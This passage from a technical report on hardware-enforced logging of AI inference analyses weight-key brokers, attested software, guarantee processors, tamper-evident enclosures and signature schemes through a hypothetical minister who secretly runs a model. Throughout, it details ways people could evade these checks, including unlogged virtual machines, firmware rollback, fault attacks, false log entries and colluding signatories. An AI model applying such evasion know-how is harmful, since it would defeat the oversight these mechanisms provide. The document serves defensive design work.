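2. A machine that is to run the model starts in a trusted execution environment and sends the broker attestation reports from its processor and its accelerators.
3. A verifier compares the reports with a list of approved measurements, and passes the accelerators' reports to the chip maker's own checking service.
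4. If everything matches, the broker sends the key into the protected environment, which decrypts the weights there.
5. The machine then answers requests, but only those that come with a log receipt.

Only the last step is new. It requires the developer to approve no software or firmware except versions that demand receipts.

The staff start their second virtual machine. Its measurement is not on the list, so the broker withholds the key and the weights stay encrypted. If they use the approved machine, they need a receipt. Nobody has to recognise inference or account for every chip in the building. The chip can run weather models without a log entry because the restriction applies only to one set of weights.

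Attaching the check to the weights also removes a difficulty with adapting Ryan's device, because loading a model's weights, like decrypting a message, is a discrete event that a log can record. But one decryption allows any number of requests. The machine could erase the weights and decrypt them again for each request, but this would be too slow for a chat service. At four bits per weight, the 229-billion-weight model takes up about 115 gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a chip at about 10 gigabytes a second, so four chips loading in parallel would need around three seconds, which is tolerable for one long job. In practice the broker would release the key for a session, and the attested software would check the receipt for each request.

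The lock is then only as reliable as that software. If a setting that switches off logging isn't measured, the broker would give the key to a machine that logs nothing. Someone could also defeat the lock by quietly adding software to the approved list. Publishing the list in a transparency log, as Apple does with its server software, would at least leave a record of the addition.

Developers have a commercial reason to want most of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) described a demonstration, built with the start-up Mithril Security, in which a model's owner leased it to an untrusted borrower. The model ran in an Intel enclave on the borrower's machine, with usage metering and an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. The demonstration used ordinary processors and was not ready for use. Nvidia now publishes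 a full design for the same kind of lease, aimed at frontier developers whose customers want to keep their data in their own buildings.

Those customers, however, want to avoid logging. In Nvidia's design, the model's owner controls the weights, while the customer decides what operational data the system may log or keep. If the ministry is the customer, the minister can decide what is logged or kept, which the receipt scheme is meant to prevent. The developer would have to make logging a condition of releasing the key, and some customers would go elsewhere.

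Who runs the broker also matters. A ministry that leases a model from a private company doesn't control the broker, but for the head of that company, or a government that has taken it over, the broker is run by the company's own employees. Splitting the decryption key helps. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that protects users' data by dividing a key among several servers. No server can rebuild the key alone, and each releases its share only to an environment that has passed attestation. The same division would work for weights, and a court, the developer and a foreign regulator could each hold a share.

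Keys can't control how a model is used once somebody has a readable copy of its weights. A one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive and can then run on any sufficiently powerful chip without a request to the broker. Readable copies are normal inside AI companies today because researchers train, test and modify models without encrypting them. To prevent such copies, Petrie and colleagues propose that chips encrypt the weights before releasing them, possibly so that only particular other chips can decrypt them. This requires special hardware on the training chips and doesn't protect copies that already exist.

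Encrypting weights for delivery doesn't keep them encrypted inside the chip. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that Nvidia's confidential mode leaves them readable in the accelerator's main memory and relies on access control to keep software out, because decrypting them on every use would be too slow. According to a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), trusted execution environments generally aim to stop software attackers, so the physical security of the building has to be judged separately from the machine's attestation. A developer who uses several makers' chips has to make several such judgements. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 writes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

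The lock doesn't restrict models that anyone may download. If the minister is content with Qwen3-32B, which CORDE ran on a single H100, the staff need no key. How much this matters depends on how much more capable the locked model is than open ones. The lock hinders a plan that needs a frontier model's skill, but not the drafting of threatening letters, which an open model can do.

### Models that need many chips

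Until recently, confidential computing protected only a single accelerator. A frontier model is too big for one chip and runs on many that constantly exchange partial results, so a lock built on confidential computing would have worked only for small models and missed the ones that worry people most. Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support among the technology's limits in 2025.

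Nvidia's Blackwell generation addressed much of the objection by encrypting NVLink, the direct links between chips. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same work with the protection on and off on a server with eight B200 chips. The protection slowed the 229-billion-weight model by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. It slowed training on eight chips by 10% to 13%, because training moves more data between chips.

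They also found losses of 30% to 40% with ordinary software settings, and traced many of them to the instructions the host sends to start calculations. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, though the arithmetic itself runs at full speed. A test program that imitates generation sent about 181 of these instructions per token step, and the steps took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as without it. When the software bundled the whole step into one instruction, the ratio fell to 1.04.

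Eight B200 chips have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, so a one-terabyte model fits in one protected server. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that Nvidia announced a next-generation, rack-sized version in January, with availability from the second half of the year. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes it as one security domain of 72 accelerators and 36 processors. Attestation has to cover the whole group, or one unprotected link could expose the rest. In one of its multi-GPU modes, Nvidia measures the switches between the chips as well as the chips.

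The rest of the objection applies to large commercial services, which spread their work over many servers. Some read prompts on one set of machines and generate replies on another. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but they expect it to be harder to protect efficiently. Protecting it may be expensive for a company with millions of users, but the minister needs only one server.

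### A processor at the chip's only door

A lock on the weights doesn't cover open models or readable copies, and a receipt for every job relies on accelerator firmware that has little information about the work. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor, which sits beside the accelerator, is meant to improve on both. Its designers could publish the whole design because it contains no trade secrets, and outsiders could inspect it far more easily than an accelerator.

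In the preferred version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. The interlock can read or block anything on that path and encrypt what leaves. It treats the accelerator as a black box. In a receipt scheme, the interlock, rather than the accelerator's own firmware, could hash each incoming request and compare it with the log entry. It would block the staff's unlogged request before it reached the accelerator, whichever model was loaded.

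The interlock could also apply the check to the output. The accelerator would start at once, hold the reply in its buffer and release it when the receipt arrived. If logging took one second, a reply that takes 0.3 seconds to compute would arrive after one second instead of 1.3, and a 30-second job would not be delayed. CORDE also has an output check, but it makes an exception for the user's own reply, which an interlock need not do.

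The reports describe a different kind of logging, meant for audits. The guarantee processor takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and keeps their hashes. Months later, an auditor can ask for the snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed between them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the records could stay on site unless something goes wrong, like an aircraft's black box. Random snapshots would probably miss a request that lasts 80 seconds.

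One option in their procedure for connecting chips into clusters is closer to a log gate. Before chips may exchange data, each guarantee processor must get permission and the other chips' public keys from an outside system. Every cluster would then be on record before it started work. If a log receipt replaced the permission, this would be a receipt scheme for clusters. But one log entry would cover everything the cluster did afterwards, and a model that fits on one chip would not need an entry.

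In the most ambitious option, the user declares the work itself. A compute graph is a list of every operation and the data it uses. With a static declaration, the user supplies the whole graph in advance, and the guarantee processor can check it against the rules before anything runs. This suits a model that does the same calculations for every token, but not a mixture-of-experts model, such as the 229-billion-weight one in Asad and Grunseid's tests, which routes each token through only some of its weights, selected during the run. With a dynamic declaration, the software declares each operation as it happens. This works for any model, but the check comes after the work has started.

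To catch false declarations, the guarantee processor would redo a random part of the arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to check the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. If it rechecked one operation in 192, it would have a 0.5% chance of catching a single false declaration and a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 1,000. The test program in Asad and Grunseid's study started 181 calculations for every token step, so the processor would almost certainly catch a falsely declared reply of even a few dozen tokens. This is much better than sampling whole requests. However, it only catches a chip that did something other than the declared operations. The staff could declare every multiplication truthfully and still call the result a rainfall simulation. Somebody would then have to work out from the graph that it was a language model, which is the same kind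 of task as doing so from a power trace, though easier.

The record might also be larger than the designers expected. They assume that each chip runs ten calculations a second and that each calculation takes one kilobyte to describe, which makes 10 kilobytes a second. A model that generates 50 tokens a second with 181 separate calculations per step would start about 9,000 calculations a second, which would take 9 megabytes a second to describe. Declaring each step as a single unit would reduce this to 50 kilobytes a second.

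Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic on an H100 would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, which is consistent with the losses later measured on Blackwell. Encrypting all traffic to and from main memory would take about 11%. The time needed is a larger obstacle. Building the guarantee processor into new chips would take one to four years, and displacing the older chips another 2.7 to 3.9, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a maker starts work.

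One suggested faster route is to replace the network card that connects a server to others. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary. A network card handles traffic between servers, but the four chips that ran the 229-billion-weight model were all in one server and communicated over NVLink. If the staff typed the request at the server itself, the card might carry none of the traffic. It could read the accelerator's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential mode blocks outside devices from doing that. The retrofit would suit a treaty on large training runs better than it suits the minister's case.

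If a frontier model's weights are locked and an outside party holds the key, attaching the check to that key is the strongest of these options that anyone could deploy soon. For open models, only a receipt for every job or an interlock would work, and both need new firmware or hardware.

| Where the check sits | Coverage | Cost | Readiness, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | Every model, including open and stolen ones; can't tell a prompt from other data | Little hardware; delays and log outages also affect work unrelated to AI | No prototype |
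| Attested logging software | Only requests sent to the attested machine; a second virtual machine escapes | About 1–3% of inference speed within one server | Parts on sale; an auditor still has to account for all other use of the chips |
| Key to the weights | One developer's locked model on any machine; no open models or readable copies | About 1–3% of inference speed, plus a key service | Key release on sale; nobody has published a version that requires a log receipt |
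| Guarantee processor with interlock | Every model on chips that have one; older chips escape | About 3% of computing power to encrypt links between chips, by estimate | Design reports only; 3.7–7.9 years from the start of work to replace older chips |

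## Tampering by someone who holds the chip

All four arrangements put the check in hardware that may be in the minister's own building. The staff there can open a server, measure it while it runs, or take out a chip and send it to a laboratory. No chip could withstand unlimited attacks of this kind, so a designer can only make an attack more expensive and more likely to be noticed.

### What "secure" can mean

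Resisting someone who has the chip on a bench with measuring equipment is much harder than resisting software attacks from the network or the host. A chip that does neither reliably may still be tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can see that somebody has interfered with it. The H100 is strongest against software attacks. Its secure boot and attestation keep customers who share a cloud machine from interfering with one another, but Ansari, citing the RAND report, notes that they do not protect the chip from physical attack. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also describes tamper response, in which a chip that detects interference deletes its secrets or destroys itself. The paper found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

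O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" protection as protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat. The CNAS report distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, like a company that would rather not file a report. Covert adversaries spend substantial sums but still don't want to be caught. Open adversaries spend very large sums and don't care whether they are discovered.

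The minister would begin as a covert adversary, because being discovered before the plan succeeded would end the minister's career and perhaps lead to prison. If the plan worked, the minister could then act openly. Ansari sorts attackers into companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states with specialised chip laboratories. The minister might be able to use a state's laboratory, but could safely tell only a few people what the work was for.

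### Protecting a check in firmware

If the receipt check is in firmware, the obvious attack is for staff to load firmware without it. Secure boot and rollback protection are meant to prevent this, but they do not block signed releases with bugs. Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a chip accepts any signed release with a version number above its stored minimum, so owners who never install the fix could exploit one flawed release indefinitely.

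CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) proposes licences as a remedy, because a chip can be designed to require the latest update before it accepts a new licence. A pure receipt scheme can't enforce updates this way, since its log accepts entries from everyone. But each log entry could include the chip's attested firmware version, so a committee could see whether a ministry was still running a release with a known flaw.

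A fault attack disturbs the chip, for example through its power supply or with a laser, so that a check gives the wrong answer even if the chip has no bug. Petrie and Aarne describe repeating the important steps, one after another or in parallel circuits, and comparing the results. If a disturbance made a check give the wrong answer once in a hundred attempts, and the chip needed three independent checks to agree, an attack would succeed about once in a million attempts. It is difficult to make the checks independent when they share a power supply.

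Petrie's firmware design compares meters, and if they disagree, the chip should discard the rest of its allowance. A receipt for an hour-long session requires a meter, unlike a receipt for a single request, so it gives an attacker one more part to tamper with.

### Thousands of blocks

The embedded design spreads the check over thousands of small circuit blocks, which makes several kinds of attack harder. One is circuit editing, which means altering the chip's wiring with laboratory tools. Petrie notes that the features on the most advanced chips are smaller than most such tools can resolve, and that an attacker would have to edit every block separately, right beside transistors the chip needs to work. An attacker might instead write programs that use only the parts of the chip no block controls. To prevent this, Petrie would have auditors check the layout to confirm that several blocks control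 each path. The auditors would also take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips to find back doors added during manufacture.

Ansari doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors leaves enough room for protection. In smart cards and payment terminals, the circuits that detect faults or keep the chip's power use from revealing its calculations need considerable area and energy. The concern about leaks does not apply to the main design, whose blocks only verify signatures and hold no secrets. It does apply to the variants that store secret keys, and every block would benefit from fault detectors. The H100 has room for this protection, since tripling the size of 10,000 blocks would raise their share of its transistors from 0.5% to 1.5%.

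With receipts, unlike licences, the chip must also check that the log entry describes the job about to run. A block that controls one adder or one switch cannot check this, because it never sees the prompt. It could check that the entry covers its own nonce. The chip would combine 10,000 nonces in a hash tree, the staff would log the root, and each block would receive a proof of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. But the entry has to be compared with the job somewhere the whole job passes through, which brings back a single point of failure. If the staff defeated only that comparison, they could log a question about road repairs and run the minister's request instead. The log would still show that the ministry had used a particular chip and model at a particular time, but it would hold the wrong hash for the request.

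### Sealed cases that disable the chip

A guarantee processor needs physical protection because it sits beside the accelerator, and an attacker could try to disconnect it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing both chips in one case. A fine mesh of conductors runs through the walls, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if anyone cuts or drills it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps them running when the power is off.

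Banks have relied on similar devices for decades. According to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, the IBM 4758, a processor that protects cryptographic keys, was the first commercial product to reach the highest level of the US government's standard for tamper resistance. Anderson and a group of students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking it. Cambridge researchers extracted a key from a 4758 through a flaw in its software, without opening the case. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating under the current standard, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. They warned that makers keep their methods secret, so outsiders have little evidence about whether the devices can be broken.

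To protect a receipt check, the case would have to respond to an attack by permanently disabling the accelerator, for example by sending a surge of voltage through it or by setting thousands of one-way links across the chip. Deleting secrets protects locked weights and the key that signs attestation reports, but it would not protect a receipt check, which relies only on public keys. An attacker who got past the check would have an ordinary accelerator. Petrie and Aarne add that the case has to disable the accelerator before the attacker reaches the guarantee logic.

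AI chips are harder to seal than banking processors, partly because they give off more heat. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 700-watt chip behind two centimetres of copper would run at 62 °C if the outside of the copper stayed at 20 °C. That temperature is manageable, but chips that give off more heat may need cooling liquid to pass through the walls of the enclosure.

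Repairs are also a problem, because the case must prevent anyone from opening it. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,000 chips, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that hardware caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If about 360 of the interruptions were hardware faults, each chip had one roughly every six and a half years, and a sealed rack of 72 chips would have one about every 33 days. Many faults need only a restart, so this overstates how often anyone would have to open the rack. A case around a single chip would still cause less trouble than one around a rack, and an attacker who opened it would gain only one chip. Larger cases are quicker to design, though, because they don't have to fit a particular chip as closely.

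A false alarm that destroys the chip would cost the owner much more than a mistaken halt by a workload classifier, because the owner could not restart the chip. A rival or a disgruntled employee might also set off the alarm on purpose. Petrie and colleagues therefore list resistance to malicious triggering as a design requirement.

### When the building's owner signs for the machine

The lock on the weights, the strongest near-term option for a frontier model, depends on attestation by server processors as well as accelerators. Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 have undermined that attestation on current servers when the attacker has the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic, since it would mean changing the processor's memory encryption.

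Sakurai proposes proving who looks after the machine. Every processor has a unique identity number. An organisation that guards its servers well signs a certificate for each of its processors' numbers, and anyone checking an attestation report also checks the certificate. In a prototype this added about five milliseconds. This makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, because an attacker's own machine would not have the company's certificate. But Sakurai leaves out attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, such as the minister's staff. *PAL*M* (2026), which describes a design for attesting to what large models have done, also assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically.

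If the staff could forge a report or read the memory of an approved machine, they might obtain the weights in readable form. They would need to succeed only once to run every later request. The key broker could reduce this risk by using Sakurai's certificates differently, releasing the weights only to processors that a court, or a company independent of the ministry, has certified as being in that organisation's own building. The ministry would then send its requests to a machine its staff could not touch. However, it could not run the model on its own premises, which some customers want to do for good reasons, such as keeping military data off other people's computers.

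### Ten thousand chips or eight

Petrie's embedded design aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. Its main adversary is a secret project outside government with a budget of about a billion dollars, which is $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. If unlocking each chip costs more than this, the defence succeeds even though a good laboratory could eventually unlock any one of them. Petrie's firmware paper similarly gives priority to cheap attacks that would work on thousands of chips.

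Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The table uses $100,000 per chip for illustration, since nobody has published the real cost.

| Work | Chips | Cost of unlocking them at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3 405B | 16,000 | $1.6 billion |
| Training DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights | 2,048 | $205 million |
| Running a very large model on a full Blackwell rack | 72 | $7.2 million |
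| Running DeepSeek V3 on one B200 server, at one byte per weight | 8 | $800,000 |
| Running a model with 229 billion weights | 4 | $400,000 |

The training figures come from Petrie and Aarne, and Asad and Grunseid ran the 229-billion-weight model on four chips. DeepSeek V3 would take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, less than half the memory of an eight-chip server. The minister would therefore spend less than a million dollars to defeat a defence that would use up a billion-dollar training project's whole budget. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing data might require breaking into one device, while escaping a licensing rule might require modifying thousands or millions. Secret inference is much closer to stealing data, because it needs only a few chips.

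The cost of tampering would have two parts, developing a method and applying it to each chip. Suppose a method takes $20 million to develop and $50,000 per chip to apply. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $520 million, nearly all of it for applying the method, while unlocking eight would cost $20.4 million, nearly all of it for development. To stop someone who needs only a few chips, designers would have to make the first success expensive, for instance by varying the design between batches so that a method for one does not work on the next. A state laboratory that had already developed a method for another purpose would have paid most of this cost.

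The minister's staff could also tolerate failures. If one attempt in ten worked and the others ruined the chip, they would use about 80 chips to get eight successes. Eighty chips is a small number in a large data centre, although an inventory might reveal the 72 ruined ones.

Inspection is also less likely to detect tampering when only a few chips have been altered. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 chips and staff have altered 1,000. An inspector who examines 29 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided the alterations are visible. If staff have altered only eight, the inspector must examine about 3,100 to have the same chance. Petrie and Aarne add that an owner might report a few altered chips as lost.

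Physical defences still help because they change who has to take part in tampering. One administrator could turn off the log on an ordinary server for an hour, but tampering with hardened chips would take specialists, equipment and probably weeks of work, and each specialist could later testify about it in court. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to confine such work to a few trusted employees because of the risk of whistleblowers. They also cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of people. They think a state could involve hundreds of people in a covert operation, but a minister plotting against the state's own constitution would have far fewer people to draw on.

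### Signatures that nobody can update

The chip must also recognise genuine signatures for as long as anyone uses it. Petrie's main block checks elliptic-curve signatures, which are compact and widely used. Its public key is wired into the silicon, so nobody can replace the key after manufacture, even a regulator responding to the theft of the matching private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from one theft. The signature method can't be replaced either. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that when cryptography built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

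An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could forge elliptic-curve signatures and so make receipts that the chips would accept for log entries that do not exist. ML-DSA is one of the main replacements, and the transparency-log specification recommends its smallest version for checkpoints. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

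Designers have reason not to rely on ML-DSA alone. The US standards agency, NIST, published it as a standard only in August 2024, and Petrie noted in 2025 that cryptographers were still reviewing quantum-resistant methods. One such method, Rainbow, was a finalist in NIST's competition when the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke it in 2022. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens recovered the secret key for one version in an average of 53 hours. The attack does not work on ML-DSA, which uses different mathematics, but it shows that a method can fail after years of expert review. Software makers can replace a broken method with an update, but a chip designed now might not go on sale for several years and could then run for several more. Its designer therefore has to guess whether cryptographers will have broken ML-DSA by the mid-2030s.

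The mix of block types in Petrie's design would limit the damage. If a third of the blocks used elliptic curves and somebody broke that method, the other two-thirds would remain locked. Every block could instead require two signatures made by different methods, though this would make each block larger. A forger would have to break both methods, and the chip would keep working after one was broken because the log could still produce both signatures. Sending a separate 64-byte elliptic-curve signature to each of 10,000 blocks takes 640 kilobytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA would bring the total to 24 megabytes. Signing the root of one tree of nonces for the whole chip would avoid most of this data.

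Signatures built only from hash functions may be the best choice for the part of the chip that nobody can change. The log already relies on hash functions, so these signatures add few new security assumptions. They are long, at almost eight kilobytes for the smallest version of NIST's standard, but the chip could use one to approve a firmware update and keep the everyday keys in the firmware. The maker could then replace those keys without replacing the chip.

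Petrie's block without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, enough for about five years of monthly renewals and some restarts, the owner may know half of the store. A new licence would then require about 25 unknown bits. Petrie estimates that guessing them would take 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second. This overstates the difficulty, because the number of unknown bits varies, making some requests much easier to guess. If every attempt faced a fresh random request, the average number needed would be about 1.8 million, which would take three weeks at the same rate. Doubling both the store and the number of bits per licence would raise that to roughly 100,000 years.

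This block suits licensing better than logging because the log operator would have to hold a copy of every block's secrets, and outsiders could not check its answers as they can check a public-key signature. A mixed design for receipts should therefore mainly combine different public-key methods.

### Inspectors or impregnable chips

In 2024 the designers of the guarantee processor wanted chips that could withstand tampering even by states. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) claimed that checks on the chip would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. This would be attractive in a treaty between rivals, since neither side would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

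Ansari (April 2026) thinks chips should be held to the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses in nuclear inspections, rather than to absolute resistance. A country may be able to break the rules, but its attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find. For companies and groups outside government, Ansari thinks it is enough that cheating costs more than complying. States can afford to alter individual chips, but altering thousands one by one would be implausibly expensive even for them. Ansari considers a back door inserted during design or manufacture the more serious danger, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

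The two positions are closer than they seem. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could break the best enclosures. By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could. They accepted that tamper evidence is enough to verify what chips have done, and asked for self-disabling cases only to guarantee what chips will do. CNAS proposes starting with tamper-evident chips and occasional inspections, then hardening later generations until inspections matter less.

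A rule that chips refuse unlogged work is a guarantee about future use, so by Petrie and Aarne's test it calls for a self-disabling case. Tamper evidence could still be enough if every likely attacker feared discovery. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends relying on tamper evidence for treaties, where countries that cheat want to stay hidden. Every attempt could expose them, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind being seen can try any method as often as necessary.

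This reasoning is weaker for the minister. If inspectors would find the tampering half the time and the punishment would be ten times as bad as success would be good, the expected punishment is five times the gain, which should deter almost anyone. But if the plan has a 90% chance of putting the minister beyond the reach of the courts, the expected punishment falls to half the gain. Ansari's test for companies doesn't fit the minister either, because complying would cost little money but leave a record that could lead to prison.

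Evidence would therefore have to reach somebody before the plan succeeded. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly signal that all is well, and that somebody investigate any chip that stops signalling. In the minister's case, an outside body would have to receive the signals, since the ministry could ignore them. Cankaya treats guards and inspections as a precondition for verification and does not rely on seals or signing keys alone. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of the countries it inspects and cannot shut down a facility remotely. An inspector who arrived the day after a chip stopped signalling would need a right to enter that the minister could not suspend.

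## Getting past an intact check: keys, vendors and false log entries

The minister's staff may never need to tamper with the chip. Even if it works as designed, they can avoid leaving a useful record by logging something untrue, getting help from whoever holds the signing keys, or using a chip that has no check. These methods require a login, a signature or an order rather than a laboratory, so they suit people with authority.

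### True receipts for false entries

A receipt proves that an entry is in the log, but not that the entry is true. Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarising a document and write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". *AuditWeave* (2026) describes the same limit in its logging library for AI-assisted work, where the record shows what somebody entered and depends on that person's honesty.

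The chip can check the technical parts of an entry but not the account name or the stated purpose, because those are facts about people. An engineer with administrator rights could run a private request under a colleague's account and label it a test. The check still stops the engineer from switching the log off for an hour, so the request leaves an entry with the right chip, model and time but the wrong person. Door and login records might then lead back to the engineer.

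Requiring a signature would make it harder for an engineer to log a false entry in a colleague's name. In the standard by Birkholz and colleagues, the issuer signs every statement, so the engineer would need the colleague's private key as well as administrator rights. Signatures also protect the colleague from being framed by a false entry. But an administrator who hands out the keys could make one for an invented employee, so somebody outside the engineering team has to keep the list of real employees.

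Staff can also make a log entry that is accurate but reveals little. If the log holds only a hash of the request, and they later delete the request and the random value mixed into it, nobody can match the hash to a request. A committee would learn only that the ministry had used a particular model on a particular afternoon. The committee could make deletion an offence, but a minister facing prison over the request itself would prefer a fine for deleting it.

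A stricter rule could prevent this. The chip would encrypt each request with a public key, with a court holding the matching private key, and run the job only after an independent archive had signed for the encrypted copy. At about 16 kilobytes each, even a billion prompts a day would add only 16 terabytes to the archive daily. The main drawback is the privacy risk, since anyone who obtained the court's key could read every request in the archive.

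### Choosing which entries to audit

An auditor who has the text of a request can run it again and check whether the model gives the recorded answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026) makes this easier for commercial services. The provider publishes a hash of its model, then records the scores behind each token it chooses and gives the user a commitment to them. The scores take up about a kilobyte per token, or 104 megabytes for the minister's 4,000-token plan and 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Auditors pose as ordinary customers and reveal themselves only after they have the answer, so a provider can't behave well just for them. The provider may delete the scores if the user doesn't ask for an audit within a set period, and in the ministry neither would ask for one because the user and the provider are on the same side.

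Somebody else therefore has to choose which entries to audit. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a peer-to-peer system for running models that chooses them by public lottery. It hashes each logged receipt together with a random number and reads the result as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below the audit rate, an auditor examines the job. At a rate of 1%, for example, a result of 0.0042 would lead to an audit. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator can't secretly exempt a friend's job.

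The random lottery number becomes public only after the logging deadline. Staff who knew it in advance could keep changing the random value in their entry until the entry escaped audit, and at a 1% audit rate their first attempt would succeed 99 times in 100.

Two numbers describe the system's auditors: the share of audited cheats they recognise and the share of audited honest jobs they wrongly condemn. Suppose auditors examine 1% of entries, recognise 90% of the false ones and wrongly condemn one in a thousand of the honest ones. They would have a 99% chance of catching a lab that had made 500 false entries, but only a 0.9% chance of catching a minister who had made one. They would also accuse about ten honest users for every million entries. A regulator could improve the odds by auditing every entry from a few sensitive offices, especially around an election. Even then, somebody would have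 to read the request to find out that a job's stated purpose was false, because rerunning the job can't reveal that.

Log entries may go unread even by those with a strong interest in them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Millions of devices use the address to look up websites. Fina put the certificates in the public logs, where they sat from February 2024 until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025, when three were still valid.

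Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a service that warns customers about suspicious certificates. Its own alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, and they were so noisy that it hadn't turned them on for all its domains. Staff also mishandled the first two outside reports. Fina said the certificates were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare only had to search for one address that it owned, whereas a parliamentary committee looking for a suspicious request would not know what to search for.

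### The lab's leadership and the cloud host

A lab's chief executive can order staff to do what the engineer had to hide, such as create an account for an invented test team. If the lab also runs its own log, the chief executive can rewrite it. *AuditWeave* acknowledges that whoever controls the storage could alter a record and recompute every hash that follows. It proposes, as future work, publishing the latest hash somewhere outside the owner's control, as witnesses do for a transparency log. With outside witnesses, the lab's leaders could still add false entries but could no longer remove true ones.

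The leadership must also be unable to change the chip's rules. Petrie and colleagues say that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could hold the power to set a guarantee processor's rules. If the owner holds it, the chief executive can delete the rule about receipts. If someone else does, the remaining evidence is the false entry and the memories of the people who helped to make it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews alongside technical checks. These work less well when the accomplices are few or loyal, and inventing an account might take only two people.

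A cloud company that hosts the chips can start a second virtual machine without logging, which defeats a check in attested software but not a check in the chip. It could also put chips without the check in the same cluster as chips that have it. Baker and colleagues describe rogue machines that pass unlogged data or instructions to compliant ones, and propose that compliant chips demand a signed certificate from every other chip in their cluster. The host could avoid this by running the whole job on older hardware. The remaining evidence would be the host's own power and billing records, which it could alter, and whatever the customer knows. The customer's knowledge helps if the host is stealing from the customer, but not if the minister is the customer.

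### Who signs the receipts

A log operator can't show the chip one history and the public another without help from witnesses. Acting alone, the operator can still delay a customer's entries or warn the minister that a committee has started searching the log. If enough witnesses collude with the operator, together they can produce receipts from a log that nobody else will see, and the chip will accept them.

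A chip could keep evidence that it had accepted receipts from a hidden log. To catch owners who hide the certificates their chips produce, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a count that can only go up and give inspectors a signed report of it on request. A chip could count receipts in the same way. If it had accepted 1,204 and the public log held 1,203 entries for it, one receipt must have come from a hidden log. The operator could add a harmless entry to the public log to make the totals match, so the chip would also need a running hash of the entries it had accepted. Rinberg and colleagues similarly suggest that inference servers remember the hashes they have seen and later check that the ledger still contains them. Fuses would be unsuitable for storing the count, because a chip that burned one for every 30-second job would use up 100 in 50 minutes.

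Splitting the signing power among several parties makes a hidden log harder to produce. Petrie proposes this for licences, because anyone who stole a regulator's only key could issue as many as they liked. Several regulators would each hold a key, and a chip would accept a licence only if perhaps two-thirds of them had signed it. Petrie would keep chip makers out of the decision, since they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity from refusing. The later paper on Petrie's embedded design recommends storing the keys in special hardware but does not cover who the authorities should be.

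With receipts, a designer has to guard both against signatories who forge a receipt and against signatories who withhold one to shut a customer out. For five signatories, each with its own key:

| Signatures the chip requires | Signatories needed to forge a receipt | Signatories needed to shut a customer out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
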